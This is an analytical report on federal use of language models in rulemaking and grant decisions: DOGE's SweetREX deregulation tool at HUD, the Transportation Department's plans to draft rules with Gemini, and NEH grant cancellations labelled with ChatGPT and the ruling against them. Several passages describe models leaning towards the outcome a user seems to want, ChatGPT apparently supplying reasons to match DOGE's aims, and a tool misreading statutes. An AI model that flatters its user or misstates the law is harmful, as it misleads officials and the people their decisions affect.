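The team built the tool around Executive Order 14219, which President Trump signed on 19 February 2025. The order gave agencies 60 days to list their regulations in seven suspect categories, such as rules that don't rest on the best reading of a statute. Many departments missed the deadline, and DOGE advertised its software as a way to finish the job in a few weeks. The slides and guides describe these steps:

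1. For each section of the regulations, the software looks up the statutes that the section, or the part it belongs to, cites as authority. It downloads their text from the official website of the US Code.
2. An LLM analyses the section against nine criteria, following a prompt of more than 8,000 words.
3. The results go into a spreadsheet with one row per section. Each row contains a recommendation to keep, delete or partly delete the section, and a reason.
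4. Staff in the HUD programme concerned respond in yellow cells.
5. HUD's lawyers upload the spreadsheet. The software returns a marked-up copy of the regulation, an NPRM and a DFR, which the lawyers edit and send to OIRA.
6. After the comment period, the software groups the comments by argument and drafts responses. The lawyers select the arguments that they want in the final rule.
7. The software emails them a draft of the final rule within minutes, and they edit and submit it.

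The last two steps may never have worked. On the slides, the comment tool is due on 1 August and the tool for final rules on 1 September. The team also promised "complex" economic analysis in "a month or so". Langmack was apparently still working on that analysis in November, because one of the files HUD withheld is named "GPT defined Econ Analysis approach 11 10 25".

According to the criteria, the LLM should flag a regulation for any of these reasons:

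1. It lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute.
2. It raises serious constitutional concerns.
3. It rests on an unlawful delegation of Congress's power to make laws.
4. It addresses a major social, political or economic issue without clear authority from Congress.
5. Its costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits.
6. It harms national interests, for instance by impeding innovation.
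7. It places undue burdens on small or private businesses.
8. It merely restates the statute.
9. It explicitly classifies people by race, whatever the intention.

The first seven follow the categories in the executive order, and DOGE also cited *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision on how judges read statutes.

### Required by law, or only allowed

A reviewer first has to respond to the column headed "Statutorily Required", where the tool has entered YES or NO. If the entry is NO, the tool recommends deleting the whole section.

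This is a stricter test than the executive order's. Congress often sets an agency a goal and lets it choose the means. Suppose Congress requires HUD to keep subsidised housing safe and allows it to make whatever rules are necessary. The October boiler test from the earlier example would probably be lawful, since faulty boilers leak carbon monoxide. But Congress never mentioned boilers, so the answer in the column could well be NO. Together with criterion 8, the column leaves little room for a regulation to survive, because a rule that repeats the statute is redundant and one that adds to it may not be required.

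Criteria 5 to 7 are about costs and burdens, and DOGE's wording for them refers to "high-level" policy considerations or judgments. But the slide on the model's inputs lists only statutes, not accident figures, compliance costs or the preamble in which an agency originally explained its rule. The LLM would have to use the text of the law and whatever it had learned in training to judge whether the boiler test was worth its cost. ACUS had declined to recommend tools for this kind of task two years earlier.

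The tool also depends on the citations in the regulations. If some of HUD's citations are as incomplete as Virginia's, SweetREX might return NO because it never received the statute that requires the rule. DOGE's slide illustrates the statute lookup with the ethics rules for HUD employees. Those rules rest partly on a presidential executive order, but the slide shows only where the software gets statutes.

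HUD withheld the contents of a slide headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the documents said that LLMs tend to lean towards the outcome their user seems to want, so a prompt that favours deregulation would produce more recommended repeals. That seems likely, although nobody outside HUD can tell how large the effect was. HUD could measure it by running the same sections with a neutral prompt. DOGE compared its tool with an unnamed "Other ai" on 13 features and gave its own a yes on every one, but accuracy was not among them.

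### Two sections on the spreadsheet

DOGE promised on two slides that agency policy and legal teams "make all the decisions". It told the same teams in its instructions that the proposed eliminations were "the default case" and that they should record any disagreement, with reasons, in the columns provided.

For the boiler rule, the tool's answer is NO. If the reviewer wants to delete the rule, she selects AGREE, and her review of its substance is done. If she wants to keep it, she selects DISAGREE and writes three or four sentences, ideally on why the rule is essential to HUD's mission, its legal duties or the integrity of a programme. She might write that the October tests find carbon monoxide leaks, that tenants can't test a boiler themselves, and that some states have no such requirement. Then she has to check the section again for clauses to delete. If the tool recommends dropping a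 clause that makes owners keep the test results for five years and she wants to keep it, she must enter the clause number in one cell and another three or four sentences in the next.

The second section requires smoke alarms in every subsidised flat. The statute expressly requires them, so the tool's answer is YES. Another reviewer finds the rule pointless, selects DISAGREE and types "Local codes already cover this." DOGE asked for only about one sentence in this case, and the reviewer doesn't have to review the section's individual clauses. The software would then use his sentence to draft a notice of proposed rulemaking and a direct final rule, even though its analysis found that Congress requires the rule.

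| Tool's answer | Reviewer's choice | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Delete | Select AGREE |
| NO | Keep | Select DISAGREE, write 3–4 sentences, then check for clauses to delete |
| YES | Keep | Select AGREE, then check for clauses to delete |
| YES | Delete | Select DISAGREE and write about one sentence |

To reject 100 recommended deletions, a reviewer would have to write 300 to 400 sentences, and more for individual clauses. To delete 100 sections against the tool's advice, she would write about 100 sentences.

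Part of this difference makes sense, because there is no point in trimming a section that HUD is about to delete. The difference in the number of sentences isn't justified in the same way. It is also backwards legally, because an agency seldom has to defend in court a decision to leave a rule alone, but it must give good reasons for a repeal, as the road-safety agency learned when it dropped its rule on automatic seatbelts and airbags. DOGE could answer that the tool has already supplied reasons for the deletions it recommends. But for the smoke alarms, the tool supplied only reasons to keep the rule, and the only argument a person gave for repeal was the reviewer's five words.

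The instructions imply that the recommendation to delete the boiler rule also stands if the reviewer never reaches its row.

DOGE warned that the software captures changes only in the spreadsheet's yellow cells. If the reviewer corrects a misquoted statute in the tool's own analysis, her correction won't reach the draft unless she explains it again in a yellow cell. The software also ignores the columns where the policy team and the lawyers record that they have finished their reviews. The shorter guide says those columns are for the department's own use. As far as the documents show, somebody could upload the spreadsheet and receive a draft repeal of a section that no lawyer had looked at.

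The form is least suited to a reviewer who wants to improve a rule. She could probably end the boiler rule's paper filing by deleting the clause that names the old form and adding a few words to another clause. DOGE allowed such minor revisions if they followed directly from a deletion. But if she wanted to move the test to September and exempt new boilers, she would have to mark the section "substantive revisions necessary". That mark, which DOGE described as a last resort, sends the section to a separate process.

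### What HUD's lawyers could change

The slides also contain a fair defence of the tool. HUD's attorneys were to "review and re-write" every NPRM and DFR before sending it to OIRA, and another slide warned them that the drafts would need their edits. Programme leaders and their lead counsel were to sign off each section. Reviewers could select EXCLUDE to remove a section from the exercise. DOGE's example reasons were procedural, such as HUD already dealing with the section in another rulemaking, but it wrote that other reasons were possible. A reviewer with a decent explanation could presumably have excluded the boiler rule.

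SweetREX was also meant to identify the most relevant passages of the statute and give a reason for each recommendation. A lawyer can look up those passages, whereas a score alone would give her nothing to look up. Having to write three sentences about each rule might also have stopped Virginia's officials from routinely declaring old rules necessary.

Any review needs a default, and a president who campaigned on deregulation can reasonably prefer repeal. But then he has made part of the decision himself rather than leaving all of it to the agency teams.

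The lawyers' rewriting doesn't fully solve the problem because it mostly comes after the choice of what to repeal. A lawyer can turn a weak preamble into a good one without asking whether tenants need the boiler test. DOGE planned to discuss reviewers' suggested changes with attorneys only "at times" and "when they are available". Elsewhere in the slides, it told staff to "Just edit and submit to OIRA". The reliability of the lawyers' check therefore depends partly on how much time they get.

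### Thirty hours or thirty-six

On a slide headed "Increase Output by 15X", DOGE estimated the average hours a lawyer spends on one regulatory section:

| Task | Lawyers alone | Lawyers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Research what the statute requires and select what to keep | 0 | 0 |
| Draft the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
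| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

These totals don't fit the claims on the slide. Cutting 30 hours to 1.2 saves 96% and increases output 25-fold, but DOGE claimed 93% and 15-fold. FedScoop reported 36 and 2.4 hours for the legal and policy teams together, and those figures do fit:

36 / 2.4 = 15

1 − 2.4 / 36 ≈ 93%

The policy team therefore probably accounts for the extra 6 hours without the tool and the extra 1.2 hours with it. This would also explain the zeros in the first row, if DOGE assumed that policy staff rather than lawyers work out what a statute requires.

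The 36 and 2.4 hours are probably the totals for all four tasks, although FedScoop described them as the time it takes to review more than 100,000 comments. For the comments alone, the slide lists ten hours of lawyers' time without the tool and 12 minutes with it. In Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), the Lever, the news outlet that first reported on the documents, put the tool's time for the comments at less than half an hour.

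A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks even on rules that the department wanted to issue quickly. The correction strengthens this objection, since a lawyer who got through 100,000 comments in ten hours would spend about a third of a second on each.

DOGE could reply that its estimate is per section, and that one rule may change many sections. At ten hours per section, a rule with 50 sections would take 500 hours, or about three months of one lawyer's time, which is believable if most of the comments are copies. But a per-section estimate is odd, since 100,000 comments take about as long to read whether the rule has one section or fifty. DOGE gave no source for any of the figures.

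If the estimates are roughly right, the worry is instead that a lawyer would have only half an hour per section for the NPRM and the DFR. That is enough to correct dates and improve some sentences, but hardly enough to check the tool's reading of an unfamiliar statute and then rewrite its draft. DOGE's slogan for HUD's teams was "Focus on Editing", but much of the 93% is time that HUD staff would have spent reading the law, the evidence or the comments.

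### What the tool did at HUD

DOGE was already claiming results in a PowerPoint presentation dated 1 July 2025, which the Washington Post obtained. In it, DOGE called the software the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool", which is almost the name on HUD's guide. According to the Post's report, which The Lowdown Blog (2025) reposted, DOGE planned to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and mark about 100,000 for removal. The tool would do most of this with "some staff feedback", a much smaller role for staff than making all the decisions.

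According to extracts from the presentation in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, the tool made "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reported this as more than a thousand deleted regulations. But a decision can be to keep a section, and a section stays in force until HUD completes a rulemaking to remove it.

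It is also unclear who made the decisions and how carefully, because nobody has published the number of reviewers or how often they disagreed with the tool. Twenty people working on nothing else for ten eight-hour days would have had about an hour and a half per section, and five people would have had 22 minutes.

Three HUD employees told the Post that the tool had recently gone through hundreds of lines of regulation, perhaps more than 1,000, though these "lines" may be rows of the spreadsheet. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that one employee also said the tool had made several errors. Its output sometimes claimed that the people who drafted HUD's regulations had misunderstood the law, when the tool itself had misread it. This account is almost the only public evidence on SweetREX's accuracy. It shows that at least one person at HUD checked the output well enough to find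 mistakes, but not how many there were or whether any remained after the review. Other employees told WIRED that the whole effort was redundant.

According to the same presentation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, had used the tool to write "100% of deregulations". That percentage doesn't show how many documents the bureau produced or how much its lawyers changed the drafts.

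A source told FedScoop that neither the released documents nor the Federal Register shows whether HUD wrote or repealed any rule because of SweetREX. HUD didn't answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool. The subject of a repeal is weak evidence of whether SweetREX prompted it. In 2026 HUD removed rules for communities whose tax benefits had expired years before, according to PolicyRisk's *HUD Deletes Rules for Communities Whose Tax Perks Expired Years Ago*. SweetREX could easily have flagged rules like these, but so could anyone in the office that ran the programme.

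HUD withheld more than 100 documents that might settle some of this, including a file called "RegulatoryAnalysisPrompt.pdf" and another that appears to be a directory of prompts for writing DFRs. It mostly relied on Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects internal discussion before a decision, and in some cases cited "deliberative AI input" as the reason. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation fears that this reasoning could shield any policy that involved an algorithm.

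John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that the exemption exists so that employees can be candid with each other, and that computers "are not entitled to candor". Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School was more sympathetic to the agency. An official may try several prompts while working through a problem, much as she might search Google, and Fagan considers much of this deliberation. His argument applies better to these experiments than to the finished prompt. If DOGE applied the same 8,000 words to every HUD regulation, they were more like a standing instruction to staff than a private thought. Democracy Forward is also seeking records on AI in deregulation through another lawsuit, against HUD, the White House budget office and two other agencies, FedScoop reported.

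### Repeal without prior comment

DOGE's advice on choosing a procedure seemed sensible. DOGE told reviewers to recommend a notice of proposed rulemaking if a deletion might be controversial or have a large impact, and a direct final rule if it was routine and unlikely to attract serious objections. It reserved interim final rules, which take effect on publication and are opened to comment afterwards, for urgent changes.

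The reviewer has to predict whether anyone will object. If she doesn't know about the carbon monoxide leaks, she may recommend a DFR for the boiler rule, and the heating engineer who found the leaks may not notice the DFR in time to object.

SweetREX was designed to produce the notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM) and the direct final rule (DFR) together because the second took hardly any extra effort. Agencies often have a good reason to prepare both, since they can withdraw the DFR if someone objects and continue with the NPRM. But the tool removes a practical reason to save DFRs for simple cases, because HUD can now try this faster route for almost any deletion with little extra work.

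A presidential memorandum of 9 April 2025, "Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations", told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the APA's good-cause exception allows. The argument is that comments are unnecessary if the law leaves the agency no choice. Agencies also had to send OIRA a one-page explanation for each regulation they had initially listed as suspect but decided not to repeal. The SweetREX spreadsheet likewise requires more explanation for keeping a rule than for repealing one.

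The argument for skipping comments works only if the regulation really is unlawful. Commenters can't change what a statute means, but they can point out that the agency has misread it, and a HUD employee reported that SweetREX misread statutes. A NO under "Statutorily Required" also doesn't mean that a rule is unlawful. HUD could be entitled to demand boiler tests that Congress never required. If an official took "not required" to mean "unlawful", the repeal could take effect before anyone outside the government could correct her. Opponents could still sue, and courts generally read the good-cause exception narrowly. A memorandum can't widen it.

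HUD has used both fast routes since then. In May, it used an interim final rule to remove a step from its environmental reviews, and invited comments only afterwards (HUD, 2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that HUD claimed good cause because no statute required the step, it duplicated other reviews, and it concerned only HUD's internal procedure. In June, HUD used a direct final rule to give several of its offices a role under its noise regulations that one office had held alone (HUD, 2026). Nothing published links either rule to SweetREX. The first question on the tool's spreadsheet is also whether a statute requires something, but a lawyer looking for rules to cut would ask that anyway.

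HUD did take comments on a more disputed repeal. In a supplemental proposal on its civil rights rules, HUD sided with the Justice Department, which had ended liability for policies that harm one racial group more than others but aren't intended to discriminate. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, a separate regulator, also considered public comments before it issued FHFA (2026), a final rule that cites Executive Order 14219. The order therefore didn't stop agencies from asking the public first. At HUD, a reviewer filling in the spreadsheet was supposed to recommend whether to ask for comments.

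## Drafting transport rules with Gemini

The Department of Transportation plans to write regulations with Google's Gemini, ProPublica reported in January 2026, citing internal records and interviews with six employees. The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. Its staff may start with a finished draft, whereas HUD staff were supposed to respond to a recommendation before SweetREX drafted anything.

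### The December demonstration

More than 100 employees, including division heads and senior lawyers, attended a demonstration in December 2025. Daniel Cohen, a lawyer at the department, had written to colleagues that it would show AI's "potential to revolutionize the way we draft rulemakings". The account of the session comes from unnamed attendees. Two remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds. One recalled him saying that it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, and one recalled him saying that most of what goes into preambles is "word salad".

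The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. According to one employee, it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which, if so, means it lacked the only part that would be legally binding. Another prompt might have fixed this, and a few keywords are a poor test of what Gemini could do with proper instructions and evidence.

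According to notes of a January meeting that ProPublica reviewed, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. The notes also quote him as saying "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone". He called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one thought it was "very much a marketing thing".

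The evidence that the department has used AI to draft a rule is weaker. One employee who had been briefed on the matter said the department had drafted a Federal Aviation Administration rule this way but had not yet published it. ProPublica did not name the rule or report how much of it AI had written.

Even if the presenter did promise 80% to 90%, the figure doesn't show how much Gemini would decide. The preamble is often much longer than the rule, so an LLM could write 90% of the words after officials had settled every requirement. But if officials give it only a topic, as the presenter did, it has to make up the requirements too.

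### A draft on valve inspections

Suppose pipeline operators must inspect their emergency shut-off valves every 12 months and complain about the cost. An official asks Gemini for a proposal with a longer interval. Nobody at the department has looked at how often valves fail or compared other ways to save money. The draft might include this:

> *Inspection* means an examination of a valve by a qualified person, on site or remotely. An operator must inspect each valve at least once every 24 months. The Department considered keeping the 12-month interval or extending it to 36 months. It proposes 24 months because modern valves are more reliable and this interval best balances safety and cost.

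The official asked only about the interval, but the definition may matter more. The words "or by remote means" could allow an operator to check a valve from a control room and never send anyone to look at it. A remote check might confirm that the valve has power without revealing that it has rusted open.

The draft also limits the options to inspecting all valves every 12, 24 or 36 months. The department could instead require annual inspections for old valves and less frequent ones for new valves. The 24-month interval looks moderate because it falls between the other two, but the draft contains no evidence that it is better than 18 months.

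The draft's reasons are also a problem, because nobody at the department considered 36 months. Gemini presumably included the sentence about modern valves being more reliable because preambles usually contain one like it. The claim may well be true, but half the valves in use could be fifty years old. If the official approves the draft, its reasons become the department's, even though nobody there held them before reading the draft. She may sincerely agree with them by then. People often adopt a colleague's reasons too, but she could ask a colleague where the 24 months came from.

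A reviewer can recognise a decision more easily in a recommendation than in draft text. On HUD's spreadsheet, the reviewer knew she was deciding whether to keep or delete a section. The valve draft contains at least three unmarked decisions (what counts as an inspection, whether all valves need the same interval, and how long it should be), so a reviewer could proofread it carefully and find nothing to correct.

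The prompt can also bias the result, as it may have done at HUD. The official's prompt assumed that the interval should be longer, so the draft was unlikely to argue for keeping it at 12 months.

A first draft by a human also narrows the options, but engineers and economists have usually gathered evidence and set out the options before anyone writes the notice, unless the agency's leaders have already decided. The department could keep this order with Gemini if the official asked it for ten ways to reduce the cost of inspections, with the strongest objection to each, and had engineers compare them before she requested a draft. The list might include an option that her staff had overlooked.

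### Who is responsible under the April 2026 rule

In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) published a final rule on its own rulemaking procedures, which took effect on 27 May. It mostly restores procedures that the department had rescinded in 2021. The rule does not mention AI, which is perhaps unsurprising because the department had proposed it in May 2025, seven months before the demonstration. It assigns each step to officials:

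| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Request a new rulemaking | The head of the agency concerned, such as the department's pipeline or aviation agency |
| Approve the request | A working group of senior officials, then a leadership council or the Regulatory Reform Officer, who is normally the deputy secretary |
| Check the draft | The agency's quality officer, for plain language and technical soundness, and its chief counsel, for legal sufficiency |
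| Review it for the department | Several offices under the Secretary, including those for policy, budget and law |
| Approve it for submission to OIRA or publication | The Secretary |

The Secretary can also start a rulemaking himself, and the Regulatory Reform Officer can waive or change the procedure for starting one.

These steps could prevent some of the trouble with the valve draft. Before developing a regulation, the head of the pipeline agency must consider whether a reasonable alternative would make it unnecessary. Her request must describe the need for the rule, its legal authority and its economic impact. If the rule is significant, the NPRM must also summarise the alternatives the agency considered, compare their costs and benefits, and explain why the agency rejected them. But an official who has already chosen 24 months could ask Gemini to add two more alternatives and reject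 them convincingly. If the rule isn't significant, the NPRM doesn't need this summary.

Every notice of proposed rulemaking must identify the material data, studies, models and other information "considered or used" in deciding to propose the rule. A commenter could argue that this includes Gemini's output if the 24 months came from it. The department could reply that Gemini only helped with the writing. The procedures don't settle the matter because they don't mention AI.

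The procedures also make Zerzan's 30-day target hard to meet. The working group meets each agency about once a month. When a draft reaches the Secretary's offices, reviewers should comment or concur within seven calendar days, and the agency should deal with their comments within 14. If both take the full time, nine days remain for approving the request, gathering evidence, analysing costs, drafting and the agency's own checks. The offices may work faster, and Zerzan may not have been counting the time before approval. But if the reviews take this long, cutting drafting to 20 minutes won't be enough to meet his target.

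### Proofreaders and reviewers

Some of the department's rule writers have decades of experience. One employee who saw the demonstration concluded that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". Three people said the presenter was not very concerned about hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs often generate. He expected staff to deal with them. One attendee called the approach "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules.

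Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the department, predicted at a summit in January that people would eventually only oversee "AI-to-AI interactions". Ascher treats this prediction as part of the plan for rulemaking, but ProPublica reports that Ubert was on a panel about the department's adoption of AI in general.

The presenter had a point about preambles, though "word salad" is too dismissive. The preamble to the April rule contains short passages on paperwork, Indian tribes and the environment, mostly explaining why various requirements don't apply. Agencies include similar passages in many rules, and an LLM could probably write them well. But in the same preamble, the department refuses a request to stop relying on complaints it is still investigating, because it would disclose the complaints and people could dispute them during the comment period. Somebody at the department should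 have thought about that decision.

Supporters can also point out that a poor draft still has to get past lawyers, OIRA and the public. But the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told ProPublica that the loss of experts made the plan especially problematic. If Gemini greatly increases the number of drafts, the remaining lawyers will have less time for each one. The valve proposal might not be significant enough to go to OIRA.

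Public comments can change what an agency adopts. The U.S. Department of Transportation made several changes to its procedures after receiving only 18 comments. An engineer could likewise suggest basing the valve inspections on age. But if her information led to a change outside the scope of the proposal, the department's procedures would call for it to consider publishing a supplemental proposal. That extra work favours the option in the first draft. Lee reported that the department uses AI to categorise comments, so a machine may also process hers before a person reads it.

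More fundamentally, Ascher argues that properly checking an LLM's draft could take as much human judgment as an ordinary rulemaking. For the valve rule, somebody would have to find the failure records, ask why remote checks are enough and compare the options Gemini left out. Gemini would still save typing, but typing probably isn't what makes rulemaking slow.

Skipping this work might not save time in the end. At the panel in July, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the US trade union federation, warned that relying too heavily on AI for deregulation could lead to more judicial scrutiny rather than more repeals, Government Executive reported. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that trying the tools would make sense, but "with a lot of skepticism".

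### What the department has acknowledged since

The U.S. Department of Transportation promises in its AI strategy for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 that "AI-assisted rulemaking" will help reduce the burden of regulation by analysing technical data and public feedback. These tasks are closer to research and comment analysis than to drafting.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) was more specific about the role of staff in an AI policy dated 26 August, although the policy's effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026". If staff use AI for a "final DOT action document", a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. A final regulation would presumably count, but a proposed one might not, even though the options narrow at the proposal stage. Validation could also vary widely. One employee might compare the 24-month interval with failure records, while another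 might only check that the citations are correct.

Under the same policy, the department automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must move anything that counts as an official record into a recordkeeping system. If nobody treats the valve prompt as a record, it could disappear before the Secretary sees the draft. Anyone who later wanted to know whether the official or Gemini chose 24 months would have to rely on the official's memory.

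The aviation rule may be equally hard to trace. Dooling writes in the abstract of a new paper that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that the text can pass undetected (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 30 September 2026). The department could therefore publish the rule without anyone outside recognising it as the one ProPublica's source described.

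## The court ruling on humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

Most information about the tools at HUD and the Transportation Department comes from slides, leaks and unnamed employees. A lawsuit over humanities grants produced better evidence, including the prompt, the chatbot's answers and sworn testimony from the people who used it.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, books, archives and exhibitions. In early April 2025, the government abruptly cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several writers sued NEH and DOGE in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them without a trial (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

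### From a spreadsheet to the termination letters

NEH normally awards grants slowly. Outside experts review the applications, staff make recommendations, and a council of private citizens advises the chair, who decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, could remember only a couple of cancellations, in cases where the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already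 searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had made lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted the grants' short descriptions to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a brief explanation, in under 120 characters.

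The words "at all" set a very low bar. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and the preservation of Boston Pops concert recordings, which would share "valuable cultural heritage". For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments, it summarised the project and added "#DEI".

Fox pasted the answers into a spreadsheet alongside the staff ratings, which became the basis of the final lists. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

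McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because of a DEI label. DOGE cancelled roughly 400 others, which had no such label, because the Biden administration had awarded them. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, therefore overstates the role of ChatGPT's outputs by calling them the basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT meant cancellation. But most grants without the label were cancelled too, so ChatGPT may have changed the recorded reason for a cancellation more often than it changed the outcome.

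### What the officials read and changed

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at each grant's description, its amount and whether any of it was still unpaid. They didn't read the applications or visit the projects' websites, and Cavanaugh considered the descriptions thorough. Fox hadn't defined DEI for ChatGPT and didn't know how it interpreted the term.

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could point to a single grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. This is stronger evidence that he didn't check the answers than a high acceptance rate alone, because the court also had the answers themselves, and many were so poor that anyone who checked them would have rejected some.

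McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted and produced reasons to match. That is plausible, but she had no test to support it, and the prompt alone may explain the results. Fox had asked for any connection at all and left almost no room for reasoning in the answer.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, read the lists critically. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the rationales, and he later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. When lawyers later showed him examples, McDonald disagreed with the labels on several, including those on plans to digitise African-American newspapers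 from California and old medical books with movable flaps.

McDonald knew enough to find mistakes but could not correct them, and the two people who could did not look for any. He did not oppose the whole exercise, though, and testified that he understood its aim to be "a clean slate", as far as possible.

DOGE also hurried McDonald. On 31 March Fox told him that "we're getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an account outside NEH. McDonald still maintained that he "was the final decider", but he couldn't explain why some grants survived and others didn't. NEH's chief information officer told one recipient that DOGE had cancelled the award and that agency staff "didn't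 realize it was happening".

### What the court decided

McMahon held that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants. Judges hear a claim of this kind only if no statute forbids review, the plaintiffs have no other adequate way to challenge the action, and the officials plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Congress had put NEH's chair in charge of the agency's grants. The president's orders gave DOGE the job of advising agency heads, and the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". But DOGE had overruled the chair at NEH, and McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". She would presumably have reached the same conclusion if Fox had sorted the grants without ChatGPT.

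She also found two violations of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. NEH pays scholars and museums to express their own ideas, so officials could not withdraw a grant because they disliked the viewpoint they saw in it, although the government may choose its own message and Congress may decline to fund some activities. The ruling protects the whaling museum as much as a film about Jewish women in slave labour during the Holocaust, because DOGE acted on the label in both cases. A more accurate chatbot would therefore not have made the cancellations lawful. The other violation, which did not involve ChatGPT, was that DOGE had penalised recipients for their supposed association with the Biden administration.

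Finally, McMahon held that DOGE had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. If the government classifies people by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion, it must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The test for classifications by sex is somewhat less strict. Hundreds of ChatGPT's rationales were based only on such a characteristic, for example "The book explores a Black-led project."

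McMahon compared two programmes about veterans. ChatGPT answered yes for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences and no for a West Texas programme for veterans and other residents to discuss writing about war. She concluded that race explained the difference. A single pair of grants can't prove this, because the descriptions differed in other ways, but Fox's testimony also supported her conclusion. He agreed with the label on a film about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black people after the Civil War, because "It's focused on a singular race." He also said he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

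The plaintiffs had also argued that it was arbitrary and capricious to cancel grants in bulk without considering each one. McMahon did not decide this claim because the plaintiffs had won on other grounds and because Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 had suggested that district courts may lack jurisdiction over such claims when they concern grants. Her opinion leaves open whether an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on a short description and one sentence from a chatbot.

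### Why the government could not blame ChatGPT

The government's lawyers argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the "context" in the descriptions and to inform the rationale. McMahon took this as blaming the chatbot and compared it to a lawyer submitting a brief with invented citations and saying that AI wrote them. DOGE had chosen ChatGPT, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She wrote that once the government adopts such classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes."

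The argument about context is better than her comparison suggests, because an official can use a chatbot to highlight passages and then make her own decision. If Fox had read the file on the Colfax film and cancelled the grant because the producers had never submitted their reports, ChatGPT's sentence about Black civil rights would have been irrelevant. But Fox had no such separate reason. He copied ChatGPT's sentences word for word into his lists. He also defended several of the labels in his deposition, and that testimony was evidence of his motive regardless of what ChatGPT had written.

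McMahon treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's decisions once Fox had adopted them without any meaningful review, but did not treat DOGE's list as McDonald's decision, although he had approved it and allowed DOGE to use his name. This distinction makes sense because Fox was free to reject any answer, whereas DOGE had overruled McDonald when he objected.

An official who approves a chatbot's output is therefore legally responsible for it, even if she hasn't really considered it. If McDonald had run the same prompt himself and accepted every answer, he would have been the decision-maker, and the holding that DOGE lacked authority would probably not have applied. The cancellations would still have violated the First Amendment and equal protection.

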